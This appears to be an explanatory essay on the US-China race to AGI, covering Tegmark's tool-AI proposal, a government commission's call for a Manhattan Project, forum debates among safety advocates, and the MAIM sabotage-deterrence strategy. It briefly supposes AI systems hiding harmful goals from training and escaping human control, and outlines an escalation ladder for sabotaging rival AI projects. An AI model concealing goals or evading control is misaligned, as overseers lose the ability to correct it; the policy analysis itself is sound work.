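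Tegmark's argument depends on AGI arriving before anyone knows how to control it. He thought AGI could come within a decade, since forecast timelines had become much shorter and several leaders of the field expected it in 5 to 15 years. The exact date did not matter to him as long as learning to control it took longer. His research group had worked on AI safety since 2017, and he saw no solution in sight. Companies mostly trained their systems not to produce harmful answers, which might leave harmful goals in place and teach the systems to hide them. He also expected the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, software tools and other programs, and said research on controlling such combinations had hardly begun.

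Tegmark challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He added that a company claiming to have a secret plan must be lying, because it might lose the race and would then want the winner to know how to control AGI. This is a good argument against keeping safety methods secret, but it doesn't prove that no company does so. A company might withhold its plan because it is unsure the plan works, or because it fears that publishing it would reveal how to build a more capable system.

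He proposed developing "tool AI" instead, which he defined as AI that people can control and that helps them achieve particular goals. He believed it could provide nearly everything people wanted from AGI, including new medicines, safer driving and better weapons. Governments would regulate it as they regulate drugs and aircraft, with stricter rules for more dangerous products. He wrote that regulators require a reactor's chance of a meltdown to be below 0.0001% a year. A company that wanted to build AGI would have to give a comparable figure for the chance of losing control of it, and governments would forbid the work until it could.

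Tegmark thought that, even before any treaty, the American and Chinese governments would each stop their own companies from building uncontrollable AGI, because neither wanted to lose power to a machine. Once both had rules in place, they would share an interest in making everyone else follow them.

### Permanent dictatorship and other replies

Tegmark's essay drew dozens of comments on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. One commenter, Noosphere89, thought the dispute was over which disaster was more likely. According to Noosphere89, Amodei had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5–25% but probably thought permanent authoritarian rule much more likely, perhaps 50–75% if nobody acted to prevent it. Someone with those beliefs might reasonably accept a dangerous race to avoid a Chinese victory.

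Another commenter suggested that the two sides might disagree less than this implies, because a dictator can rule through AI only if people can control AI at all:

P(permanent dictatorship) = P(permanent dictatorship, if people keep control) × P(people keep control)

Suppose two people both think that controllable AGI would have a 70% chance of leading to permanent dictatorship. One thinks there is a 90% chance that people will keep control, and so puts the overall risk of dictatorship at 63%. The other puts the chance of control at 10% and the overall risk at 7%, and the gap between them comes entirely from their disagreement about whether engineers can make AGI controllable.

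Tegmark answered that even someone who feared dictatorship more should not build AGI without a convincing way to control it. He argued that both countries could develop more powerful tool AI instead, and that nuclear deterrence would still stop either from conquering the other. This answer works only if China also stops at tool AI. Tegmark thought it would, and said that China's leaders seemed more worried about the risk than Western ones. Others later investigated this claim about Chinese aims in detail.

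Several commenters doubted that self-interest would be enough to make governments stop. They argued that a government might accept some risk of losing control if it thought the alternative was domination by its rival, and that it could enforce safety rules on consumer products while its armed forces developed AGI in secret. One commenter, Akash, who also preferred cooperation, asked Tegmark whether any evidence about China would make him support the entente strategy. Tegmark repeated that both governments had reason to stop, but did not say what he would recommend if one refused.

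The most persuasive reply was that racing can be rational even when a takeover by AI is very likely. If the United States is confident that China will build AGI anyway, stopping only changes who takes the risk and who wins if the AI does not take over. Another participant pointed out that warnings could backfire. People who believe they can study a dangerous AI safely in a laboratory may want one even more urgently once they hear how dangerous it is, to learn what their enemies are about to have.

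Critics also attacked the definition of tool AI. If "tool AI" just means AI that people can control, then telling people to build it is telling them to build AI safely, which everyone already accepted. The difficult cases are general assistants and systems that act on their own. One reader warned that a harmless assistant could write the code for a harmful AI if somebody asked, and Tegmark agreed that the rules would have to ban assistants with no restrictions. Another reader expected AGI to become cheap enough within ten years to train on home computers. Enforcing a ban would then require governments to confiscate powerful personal computers and inspect one another's secret military sites.

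Others questioned whether an American victory would be a victory for democracy. A president with a superintelligent army would no longer need Congress, the courts or the loyalty of soldiers. Aschenbrenner's account of how a dictator could make his rule permanent applies to such a president too. He admitted that anyone would find such power hard to resist, but hoped that the American constitution would be strong enough to check it.

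### An example with numbers

A simple calculation, with numbers invented for illustration, shows which of these disagreements matter most. From the American government's point of view, an American victory with AI under control is worth 1, a Chinese victory with AI under control is worth 0.3, and a catastrophe is worth 0. If both countries hold back, the outcome is worth 0.8, because they give up some benefits of AGI but avoid its dangers.

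Suppose that an outcome in which the winner keeps control of AI is worth 1 if the United States wins and 0.3 if China wins, and that losing control is worth 0. If the United States has a 70% chance of winning a race, and the winner has a 50% chance of losing control, racing is worth 0.5 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.395. If the United States stops, China has no competitor and can be more careful, so suppose the risk falls to 30%. Stopping is then worth 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so racing is better despite its 50% chance of catastrophe. If the risk in a race is 90%, racing is worth 0.1 × 0.79 = 0.079, and letting China proceed is better. The two options are equal when the risk in a race is about 73%.

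The United States might also persuade China to stop by stopping first. If *q* is the chance of that, stopping is worth 0.8*q* + 0.21(1 − *q*). The last column gives the value of *q* above which stopping is better than racing:

| Risk of losing control in a race | Value of racing | Chance needed that China also stops |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.711 | 85% |
| 30% | 0.553 | 58% |
| 50% | 0.395 | 31% |
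| 70% | 0.237 | 5% |
| 90% | 0.079 | 0% |

Even if the risk of a race is high, Tegmark is right only if a race is much more dangerous than a single project or there is a reasonable chance that China would stop too. His conclusion follows at 90% in this example partly because China alone would run a risk of only 30%. If control is a technical problem that nobody can solve in time, China alone would also face a 90% risk. Letting it proceed would then be worth only 0.03, and racing, at 0.079, would be slightly better. Even in that case, a 7% chance of China stopping would be enough to make Tegmark right.

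Fear of dictatorship lowers the value a person assigns to a Chinese victory. Someone who thinks permanent Chinese rule would be as bad as extinction values a Chinese victory at 0, and will prefer racing to letting China proceed unless racing is certain to end in catastrophe. Someone who values it above 0.64 would let China proceed if racing carried a 50% risk of catastrophe. If the danger of one-man rule in Washington lowers the value of an American victory from 1 to 0.7, racing at that risk is worth 0.29 instead of 0.395.

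The example also shows how much Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the leader slowing down. Suppose that chip controls and better security raise America's chance of winning from 70% to 90%. If the risk remains 50%, the value of racing rises only from 0.395 to 0.465. If the United States also uses its lead to reduce the risk to 20%, the value rises to 0.744, nearly as high as that of mutual restraint. Most of the gain comes from the extra safety. A coalition that follows Amodei's advice to scale quickly, but never slows down to use its lead, gets only the increase to 0.465.

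Whether a treaty could last depends on what a country gains by breaking it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, describes an ordinary nuclear arms race in which a country loses 1 point by building weapons and takes 2 from its rival if it gets them first. A country gains 1 if it alone builds, loses 2 if only its rival does, and loses 1 if both do. In this prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by building whether or not its rival does, so both build and end up worse off than if neither had.

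With the numbers used here, if China stops and the United States secretly continues at a 30% risk, the result is worth 0.7 to the United States, less than the 0.8 it would get by stopping too. Neither country would want to cheat if it trusted the other, but each would race if it expected the other to race. A country gains by cheating only if a single developer's risk is below 20%. When Aschenbrenner said that any treaty would collapse because breaking it was so tempting, he was assuming that a country working alone and in secret could probably keep control.

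Two RAND studies have since modelled the race formally. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Both tend to accelerate if the advantage of being first is greater than the perceived risk. If the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. One of the two countries always develops AGI, so the model excludes the outcome Tegmark wanted. It also assumes that both governments hold the same beliefs about the danger, although a government that thinks the risk is small has much less reason to cooperate. RAND lists Open Philanthropy among the donors who helped fund the study, and states that donors have no influence on its findings.

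*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) started with a game in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but sabotage each other instead. Adding surprise weapons and the option of attacking first made the conflict worse, but adding the accumulated risk of catastrophe could make cooperation possible.

Companies can face the same problem as countries. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Once the market is large enough, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A company's decision to race is therefore poor evidence that it considers the race worth winning.

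People seem to reason in roughly this way. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants advised the American government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who worried more about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage. Their advice followed from their premises, which fits reasoned agreement, but the exercise doesn't show where they got those premises.

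Tegmark later wrote that people who identify with AI safety had increasingly split into two camps. He opposed the camp that wanted to "Race to superintelligence safely", typically because its members thought superintelligence was inevitable and their own side had better build it. In the example, this amounts to assuming that China will never stop, which makes racing the better choice at any risk up to 73%.

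## The dispute over whether Washington changed what safety advocates believe

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made racing to AGI its top recommendation. Over the next few days, effective altruists argued on the EA Forum about whether they had helped bring this about. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, suggested that many safety advocates had become hawkish after working in Washington, where disagreeing about China put them at a disadvantage.

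### A "Manhattan Project" for AGI

USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, with multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also asked for AI equipment to be given a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest priority, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. Another of its 32 recommendations called for more staff to enforce export controls and a task force to find ways of limiting China's access to advanced technology. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, which aimed to speed up American AI and slow down China's.

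Their definition of AGI is inconsistent. It covers systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", but adds that they would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which a system that only equalled people would not do. None of the 32 recommendations deals with AI safety.

The commissioners gave no evidence that China was trying to build AGI. Their 793-page report mentions AGI only a few times, always in passages recommending the programme. Even so, Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024).

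The commissioners argued instead for the value of being first. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the report's technology chapter, argues that a lead in technologies with first-mover advantages will tip the balance of power. Michael Kuiken, another commissioner, told Axios (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading toward AGI and that the United States had to get there first. This argument doesn't depend on China having an AGI project, but to justify hurrying at the expense of safety, the commissioners also needed to show that a rival was close behind.

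Later work has cast doubt on the view that the two countries are racing for the same prize. Participants at a meeting reported on by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) warned against this view because China was putting more weight on spreading AI through its existing industries. In USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), the Commission's own researchers examined that strategy and found that China's open models need less computing power to use, so its factories could gain an advantage from AI even if American chip controls succeeded.

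### Where the commissioners got the idea

The Commission heard 59 witnesses in 2024. Its hearing on emerging technologies took place on 1 February, four months before Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*. The agenda in USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024) lists two witnesses from CSET, Jason Matheny's old organisation, and two from RAND, his new one.

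Michael Dickens, a regular writer on the EA Forum, searched the witness list for organisations close to effective altruism and identified only CSET. He skimmed its two testimonies and thought their tone vaguely favoured an arms race, but found no clear call for one. CSET's summary of one testimony fits that reading. It recommends accurate, evidence-based assessments of Chinese technology, careful limits on American investment in Chinese military AI, and cooperation with allies to track investment. Dickens didn't consider the RAND witnesses, who spoke on a panel about China's military use of AI and quantum technology.

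At the hearing, which he co-chaired, Helberg was already saying that "tech dominance should be our north star," according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America, a trade lobby group. He argued that if China, with four times America's population, caught up in technology, its economy would become four times the size of America's. He was talking about technology in general, and no panel at the hearing was devoted to AGI.

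The commissioners stopped updating their report on 11 October, so they had four months to read Aschenbrenner. David Mathers, another forum user, searched the text and did not find Aschenbrenner's name, though he added that this proved little. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that people in Silicon Valley's AI circles had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, and that Aschenbrenner brought it to a wider audience. The commissioners probably wanted American dominance already and took the idea of AGI from that discussion, which safety advocates had done much to start. No published document confirms this.

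### The argument about responsibility

The longest debate took place in *Ben_West's Quick takes* (2021), a running page of short posts by Ben West, a former EA Forum moderator. On the day of the Commission's announcement, West wrote that he used to find it a bit silly and self-important to worry that talking about AI's power might start an arms race. He had assumed defence officials would never listen to "random internet charity nerds", but now they were.

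Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thought Aschenbrenner's essay might have done enough harm to make effective altruism net negative for the world. A user called sapphire reported crying all day. Dickens answered that the commissioners had ignored the movement's main message, since most effective altruists working on AI safety opposed arms races and worried most about losing control of AI. West later suggested that officials had picked the ideas that spread most easily and fitted them to what they already believed.

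People also disagreed about whether Aschenbrenner counted as an effective altruist. He had worked at the Future Fund, a charity funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre close to the movement. But a user called JWS had not seen him call himself an effective altruist recently.

*US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (Larks, 2024) started a second discussion the same day. In it, Habryka doubted that Aschenbrenner would have written the essay without the wider community, and mentioned the mentorship of "Holden" (Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy). A participant replied that nuclear weapons also depended on the physicists of the 1930s, but that this did not make all of those physicists responsible for the bomb.

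Another critic blamed the warnings. The critic argued that safety advocates had spent years telling people that superintelligence was near and immensely powerful, so they should have expected somebody to ignore the danger and try to build it first. Someone replied by asking whether advocates should have lied, and pointed out that many had kept quiet about how powerful AI might become. Warning about a powerful technology may encourage people to build it, but the exchange is not evidence that safety advocates had become hawks.

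### Habryka's claim about Washington

Habryka thought Dickens was too confident that the movement opposed a race. He had heard that policy specialists close to Open Philanthropy had been hawkish for years, and he suspected that a fairly large fraction of the movement's policy people would have supported something like the Commission's plan, or at least not resisted it. He was careful to explain how little he knew:

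| Claim | Basis | Habryka's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Several key policy leaders "basically agreed with the China part" of *Situational Awareness* | Rumours from people he thought sensible | About 50% |
| Anthropic had long given the need to beat China as a main reason for making AI more capable | Accounts from many people | About 80% |
| People mostly became hawkish after spending time in Washington | His own impression | "But I am not sure" |

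He asked Karnofsky, Matheny and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy to explain their positions. None answered in the thread. Habryka also warned that somebody could be very worried about China without wanting a Manhattan Project.

He argued that people in Washington face serious consequences for seeming friendly to China. The consequences are worse for those who also believe that AI will be very powerful, because their colleagues struggle to understand why they feel no urgency about building it before China does. People who worked there therefore began to adopt hawkish positions.

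This could mean that people adopt a hawkish position in public while keeping a different one in private, or that they come to believe it. It could also mean that employers prefer hawks, so the average opinion changes without anyone changing their mind. Habryka named no one whose views had changed, and no one in the thread described such a change in themselves.

A congressman's remarks suggest that speaking openly was riskier for some people than for others. According to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Raja Krishnamoorthi told a House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it's safe". As a senior Democrat, he could say so at little risk. A young researcher who depends on the good opinion of officials might be more cautious, and even Krishnamoorthi did not say that beating China was unnecessary.

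### What others remembered

Dicentra, a pseudonymous user, was among those who remembered CSET as a moderating influence. Dicentra said effective altruists had supported its work because they feared that inflated claims about Chinese AI would encourage an arms race. Dicentra agreed that some of the same people favoured chip controls, but thought they did so partly because the controls held China back without directly speeding up American AI. Habryka called the controls a central example of hawkishness, because everything he had read about them described beating China in AI as the main purpose.

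Dicentra and Habryka disagreed less than they seemed to. Dicentra accepted that some of these people wanted overwhelming dominance over China, but said they did not want to get it by investing heavily in AI. A supporter of chip controls could therefore be a hawk and still oppose the Commission's Manhattan Project. Habryka praised Helen Toner of CSET for writing against hawkish views, but said many people worried about extinction had expressed very hawkish opinions at a recent AI security conference in Las Vegas.

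A user known as AGB remembered the change going in the opposite direction. AGB thought the argument that "we need to beat China" had been much more popular among effective altruists two to four years earlier, and had been the mainstream position just before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. As an example, AGB cited an August 2022 post in which the blogger Scott Alexander called China the biggest obstacle to slowing AI through regulation. West remembered things differently, and Dickens thought Alexander's post implied that an agreement with China would be easier than solving alignment.

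If AGB is right, people could have already believed the argument when they arrived in Washington and kept believing it while the rest of the movement moved on, which AGB called "lag". The consequences of dissent might still explain why they kept believing it, but that is a weaker claim than Habryka's.

Habryka and Dickens also discussed whether the hawks' position made sense. Dickens thought that pushing for an arms race was wrong even if there was only a 5% chance that alignment would prove hard. Habryka replied that many of the people he had in mind considered AI that served China's values about as bad as AI that escaped control. To them, a 5% risk could be worth taking if China had a more than 5% chance of getting AI it could control.

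An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that comparison. Suppose that without a race there is a 5% chance of losing control of AI, and that if people keep control, China has a 30% chance of winning. A race raises the first figure to 15% and lowers the second to 10%:

| | Loss of control | Chinese victory |
|---|---|---|
| No race | 5% | 95% × 30% = 28.5% |
| Race | 15% | 85% × 10% = 8.5% |

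The race raises the chance of losing control of AI by 10 percentage points and lowers the chance of a Chinese victory by 20, so it is worth running only if a Chinese victory is more than half as bad as losing control. Dickens thought it was much less bad, since the Chinese government presumably wants people to exist and mostly have good lives. Habryka agreed, but said the opposite opinion was fairly common among effective altruists in AI policy. Expertise in AI safety does little to settle which opinion is right, because the question is about the Chinese government. Colleagues in Washington could plausibly have influenced a newcomer's judgement on that, through good arguments as well as social pressure.

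### National-security language as a tactic

Some advocates used the hawks' language without sharing all of their beliefs. In August 2023 Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, emailed the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, to complain about a milder form of this in its newsletter. The newsletter had stated that "China has made several efforts to preserve their chip access", and listed smuggling, buying chips just under the legal limit, and investing in a domestic chip industry as examples.

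Sourbut questioned the newsletter's use of "China", because smugglers, technology companies and the government were different actors with different aims. He pointed out that Nvidia, an American company, had designed chips to fall just under the limit. He thought Google and Microsoft cared much more about each other's supply of chips than about Alibaba's. He wanted the newsletter to name the people and organisations involved, because he thought talk of two nations in conflict made readers think less clearly and overlook chances to cooperate.

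When Sourbut published the email, a reader replied that people have good reasons to think of Google or OpenAI as American, since these companies pay taxes and hire people in the United States, obey its laws, and could give it an advantage in a war. Sourbut conceded that governments influenced AI through measures such as chip controls, but thought they had not yet steered its development as they had the space race.

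Sourbut wondered whether something was preventing better-informed people from speaking more clearly, but thought it more likely that the labels "US" and "China" carry so much political meaning that they distort how people see the subject. Unlike Habryka's explanation, this one requires no pressure from officials. A newsletter writer in San Francisco could come to see AI as a contest between two countries just by describing it that way.

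Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes long reviews of AI news, deliberately used the language of the race with China in May 2025. The Trump administration was scrapping the Diffusion Rule, which limited chip exports worldwide. In *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, Zvi (2025) argued that a government that put winning the race first should at least "try and actually win it". He disagreed with putting victory over China ahead of human survival.

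Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, called this "jumping down the slippery slope". He meant that someone who expects a bad outcome can get so irritated by other people's poor reasoning that they help bring that outcome about. Ngo compared Mowshowitz to an engineer in an old joke about the French Revolution. The guillotine has jammed twice, sparing two prisoners, and the engineer, who is next, offers to explain how to fix it. Ngo saw no reason for a safety advocate to correct Washington if it was undermining its own effort to win the AI race, and he thought trying to win worked against international cooperation. He gave *Situational Awareness* as another example of the mistake.

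A LessWrong user called orthonormal defended Mowshowitz with a logical argument:

- X: it is good for the United States to build superintelligence quickly, before China.
- Y: the government should make it harder for China to catch up by restricting chip exports.
- Z: nobody should build superintelligence soon.

Mowshowitz believes Z and thinks it leads to Y. His readers in government believe X but reject Y. By showing them that X also leads to Y, he can win their support for Y without endorsing X.

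This is a good defence of Mowshowitz's argument about chip exports, but it works less well for the rest of the post, where he also complained that Washington was failing to build nuclear power for data centres and driving away talented immigrants. Both complaints follow from the premise he borrowed, since more electricity and more researchers would help America build superintelligence sooner. But somebody who wants nobody to build it soon has a reason to prefer the shortages. An advocate who borrows a premise to defend one policy may therefore end up supporting other policies that make the danger worse.

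Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, took Ngo's point further and welcomed American mistakes that slowed AI down. Ruthenis would rather have three more years before AGI than trust American companies to be more careful than Chinese ones. But Ruthenis acknowledged a better argument for keeping chips in Western hands, that Western governments could then ban AGI research more easily if they came to see the danger.

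### Measures that serve both aims

The argument for borrowing the hawks' language is that officials respond to it. As the Trump administration prepared to take office, an EA Forum commenter predicted that many effective altruists would defend this approach by saying that their movement was too weak to change how Washington saw China and had little time before AGI. They would conclude that the movement could achieve more by helping to slow China down and asking for whatever safety improvements officials would accept than by making itself irrelevant.

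After the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, closed in 2025, a forum user argued that advocates could present checks on the location of chips as ordinary law enforcement. The United States has rules about where advanced chips may go, buyers are breaking them, and a chip is harder to smuggle if officials can verify its location. Advocates can make this case without claiming that China is about to win a race.

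A second user was more doubtful. They accepted that safety advocates needed national-security experts, who know most about making treaties between rivals. The user also thought slowing China might let the leading country be more careful, and would have preferred an American victory if forced to choose. But they feared that trying to contain Chinese AI could damage relations and lead to war, and were uneasy about allying with institutions that had supported mass killings in Indonesia during the Cold War.

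In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends a registry of who owns advanced chips, alongside preparations for working with America's adversaries. A government can use a registry to catch smugglers, and two governments that have agreed to limit AI can use registries to check that neither is hiding a large data centre.

Measures like these are the safest to promote in the language of national security because, unlike a crash programme to build AGI, they remain useful if relations with China improve. The Commission's report also shows the risk of relying on arguments that officials respond to. The commissioners accepted that AGI would be enormously powerful, as safety advocates had long argued, but recommended nothing to make it safe.

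### Tactics, drift or honest change

An advocate who repeats an argument for tactical reasons may gradually come to believe it, which is known here as belief drift. From outside, this can look like several other things:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Tactics | The advocate uses the argument with officials but rejects it in private or with other audiences |
| Belief drift | The advocate first uses the argument as a tactic, later defends it where it brings no benefit, and can point to no new evidence |
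| Honest updating | The advocate names the new evidence at the time, and is willing to change back if it proves wrong |
| Selection | Employers hire people who already agree, while dissenters leave or keep quiet |
| Lag | The advocate keeps an opinion that most of the movement used to hold |

Psychologists have found that arguing for something can change what the speaker believes. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks, then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next person that the tasks were enjoyable. The students who got $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those who got $20 did. Festinger and Carlsmith concluded that people with little excuse for a lie reduce their discomfort by starting to believe it.

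Later research supports the effect better than it supports this explanation. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues published a study from 39 laboratories in which people wrote essays against their own opinions. Their attitudes differed from those of people who wrote neutral essays, but reminding them that they were free to refuse made no significant difference. If discomfort at having chosen to argue the other side caused the change, the reminder should have mattered.

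Debating competitions resemble policy advocacy more closely than laboratory studies do. Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele reported in 2022 that debaters randomly assigned to a side became more confident in it and more inclined to believe facts that favoured it. Neither an hour of hearing the opposing arguments nor larger rewards for accuracy removed the effect. It was smaller than in laboratory studies, and none of these experiments followed people for years, so they show only that advocates' beliefs could plausibly drift towards the case they argue. The same process could affect people who campaign for a pause in AI development and spend every day arguing that China would agree to one.

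Nobody seems to have published a survey of safety advocates' views on China before and after they worked in Washington. The few people with dated records of their views do not fit Habryka's account well. Mowshowitz was using a tactic, since he rejected the premise in the same post that relied on it. Ben Buchanan says that he and his colleagues were already convinced of the importance of computing power when they arrived at the White House. Amodei warned about a race in 2017 and recommended the entente strategy in 2024, but he changed his emphasis while working at AI companies in San Francisco. If Habryka's information about Anthropic is correct, the change came well before 2024. A company that needs a reason to build more capable AI also has its own motive to find the argument convincing.

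Sourbut is unusual because he took a government job, at Britain's AI Safety Institute, after publishing his complaint. He later wrote that he still stood by his main points, and he was encouraged that the United States and China had both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023. But he added that he had mostly avoided public comment on AI and politics since becoming a civil servant. If people with similar opinions in Washington have also gone quiet, outsiders will hear mainly from the hawks and may conclude that everyone else has come to agree with them.

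## A joint strategy by a safety researcher and two advocates of American power

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published a plan for superintelligence with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, two prominent advocates of American technological power. Safety advocates and hawks could support the same chip controls for different reasons, but a joint plan required the three to agree on a text. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) opposed an American dash to build superintelligence first, because they expected rivals to sabotage it. They also wanted the United States to make its own advanced chips and use more AI in its armed forces.

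### The three authors

In 2023 Hendrycks's centre published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hendrycks also advised Elon Musk's xAI and, from November 2024, Wang's Scale AI. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, had led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which wanted the United States to stay ahead of China in chips.

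Alexandr Wang grew up in Los Alamos, the home of the original Manhattan Project, where his parents were physicists. His company, Scale AI, prepares data for training AI and works for the Pentagon. On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, he ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read, "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war." He told Albergotti (2025), in an interview for *Scale AI CEO to Trump*, "Safety is not the number one goal. Leadership is the number one goal."

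In a letter on Scale AI's website, Wang complained that the US government spent about 90% of its AI money on algorithms. He wanted it to spend more like leading companies, which put roughly 60% into computing power, 30% into data and 10% into algorithms. That would have meant more public money for data, which is Scale AI's business. He also asked for government standards for testing AI systems, but did not mention superintelligence or loss of control.

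### Deterrence through sabotage

The authors called their main proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

They reason that if a country builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, that country may be able to dominate all others, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. A rival that has fallen behind therefore has good reason to sabotage the project before it is finished, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to try to build superintelligence.

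A state would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. If that failed, it could move up an "escalation ladder" to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people.

Deterrence of this kind requires each side to leave its own projects open to attack. The paper proposed that governments explain in advance how they would respond, build data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them. An AI inspector might read a rival's code and report only whether it complied. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a LessWrong post presenting the paper, Hendrycks called security against a superpower a "remarkably daunting task" and arguably much less crucial than security against terrorists and insiders. Aschenbrenner,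 who feared Chinese theft, had wanted AI projects secured against a superpower. Under MAIM, theft might even reduce tensions, since a rival that can copy a system has less need to destroy it.

One LessWrong reader liked that the strategy requires a government to believe only that superintelligence is possible, not that it would be hard to control. Hawks who fear Chinese domination and safety advocates who fear an uncontrolled AI can both support the threat of sabotage.

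### Chips, terrorists and competition

The authors' second aim was to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states, because they thought nobody could reliably deter such groups. They wanted governments to treat advanced chips like the ingredients of nuclear and chemical weapons. Officials would record who owned each chip, inspect data centres, watch them with cameras that reveal tampering, and punish smuggling more heavily. Chips would be able to report their location, an idea that later appeared in bills before Congress. Companies would protect model weights from theft and block dangerous requests.

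Hendrycks distinguished this from denying chips to powerful countries, which he called "worth considering" but not the paper's focus. The United States wants Russia to keep track of its own nuclear material, and he thought China and the United States had a similar interest in each other's chip records. The controls of October 2022, however, were directed at China itself. The authors also wanted stronger enforcement of export controls, so a hawk could support this part of the plan without giving up the policy on China.

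Their proposals for competition were closer to what hawks already wanted. They called for AI-enabled weapons, careful use of AI in military command, and American factories for advanced chips in case of a crisis over Taiwan. They also proposed legal limits on what AI agents may do and measures to cope with rapid automation.

The American chip factories could weaken deterrence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defence of the plan, lists fragile chip supply chains among the reasons states could stop a rival's project. A secure American supply would remove one of the less violent ways for China to stop an American project.

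### The case against an American monopoly

Four months earlier, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. Hendrycks argued that rivals would easily find and attack the project's data centres. Many researchers at American laboratories had family or backgrounds in rival countries, and many others would fail to get security clearances. Protecting the project against a superpower would also take so much time and money that American AI would become less competitive.

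The paper's doctrine broke with the hawks. The United States was ahead in 2025, so the most likely first target was an American project. Schmidt and Wang had signed a paper that gave China a strategic reason, and arguably a justification, for sabotaging it.

The authors presented the idea differently to a wider public in a TIME article the same week, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*. They asked readers to imagine that China had taken the lead and the United States had to respond. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety told policymakers to adopt the strategy "to ensure U.S. leadership".

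### Could a rival detect the project in time?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney listed seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work, including a clear red line, visible attacks and a reliable ability to strike back. They thought AI failed four of them and might fail the other three. A missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else, but a country could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which looked serious enough to justify an attack.

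David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, pointed out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the plan's reasoning was circular. A state would need inspections to know whether its rival had crossed the red line, yet it was expected to obtain those inspections by threatening sabotage if the rival crossed it. He also thought fully automated research might produce superintelligence too quickly for anyone to respond. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold agreed that observing a rival's progress was harder than the authors admitted. His article appeared in AI Frontiers, where Hendrycks is editor-in-chief.

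Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most forecasts allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence. They added that a red line can deter without being precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

The comparison is only partly convincing, because an attacker who blacks out a country knows it has done something drastic, while a laboratory that automates one more research task may not know it has crossed a line. Abecassis suggested drawing the line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders could monitor. That would solve much of the problem, but it would stop advanced AI development, which Schmidt and Wang had not agreed to.

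### Would sabotage work without starting a war?

Abecassis doubted that sabotage could do more than delay a determined country. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In war games he had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them.

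Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) made a related objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary. They argued that a country that obeys the threat gives up its AI programme, while one that ignores it risks losing the programme, so a country may as well ignore the threat.

Suppose a project costs 1 and success is worth 100. Sabotage then deters a government only if it works more than 99% of the time. If attempting the project also brings a 10% chance of a war that would do 500 in damage, the expected loss rises from 1 to 51, and sabotage needs to work only just over 49% of the time. In this example, deterrence depends mostly on the risk of war, which the authors wanted to reduce.

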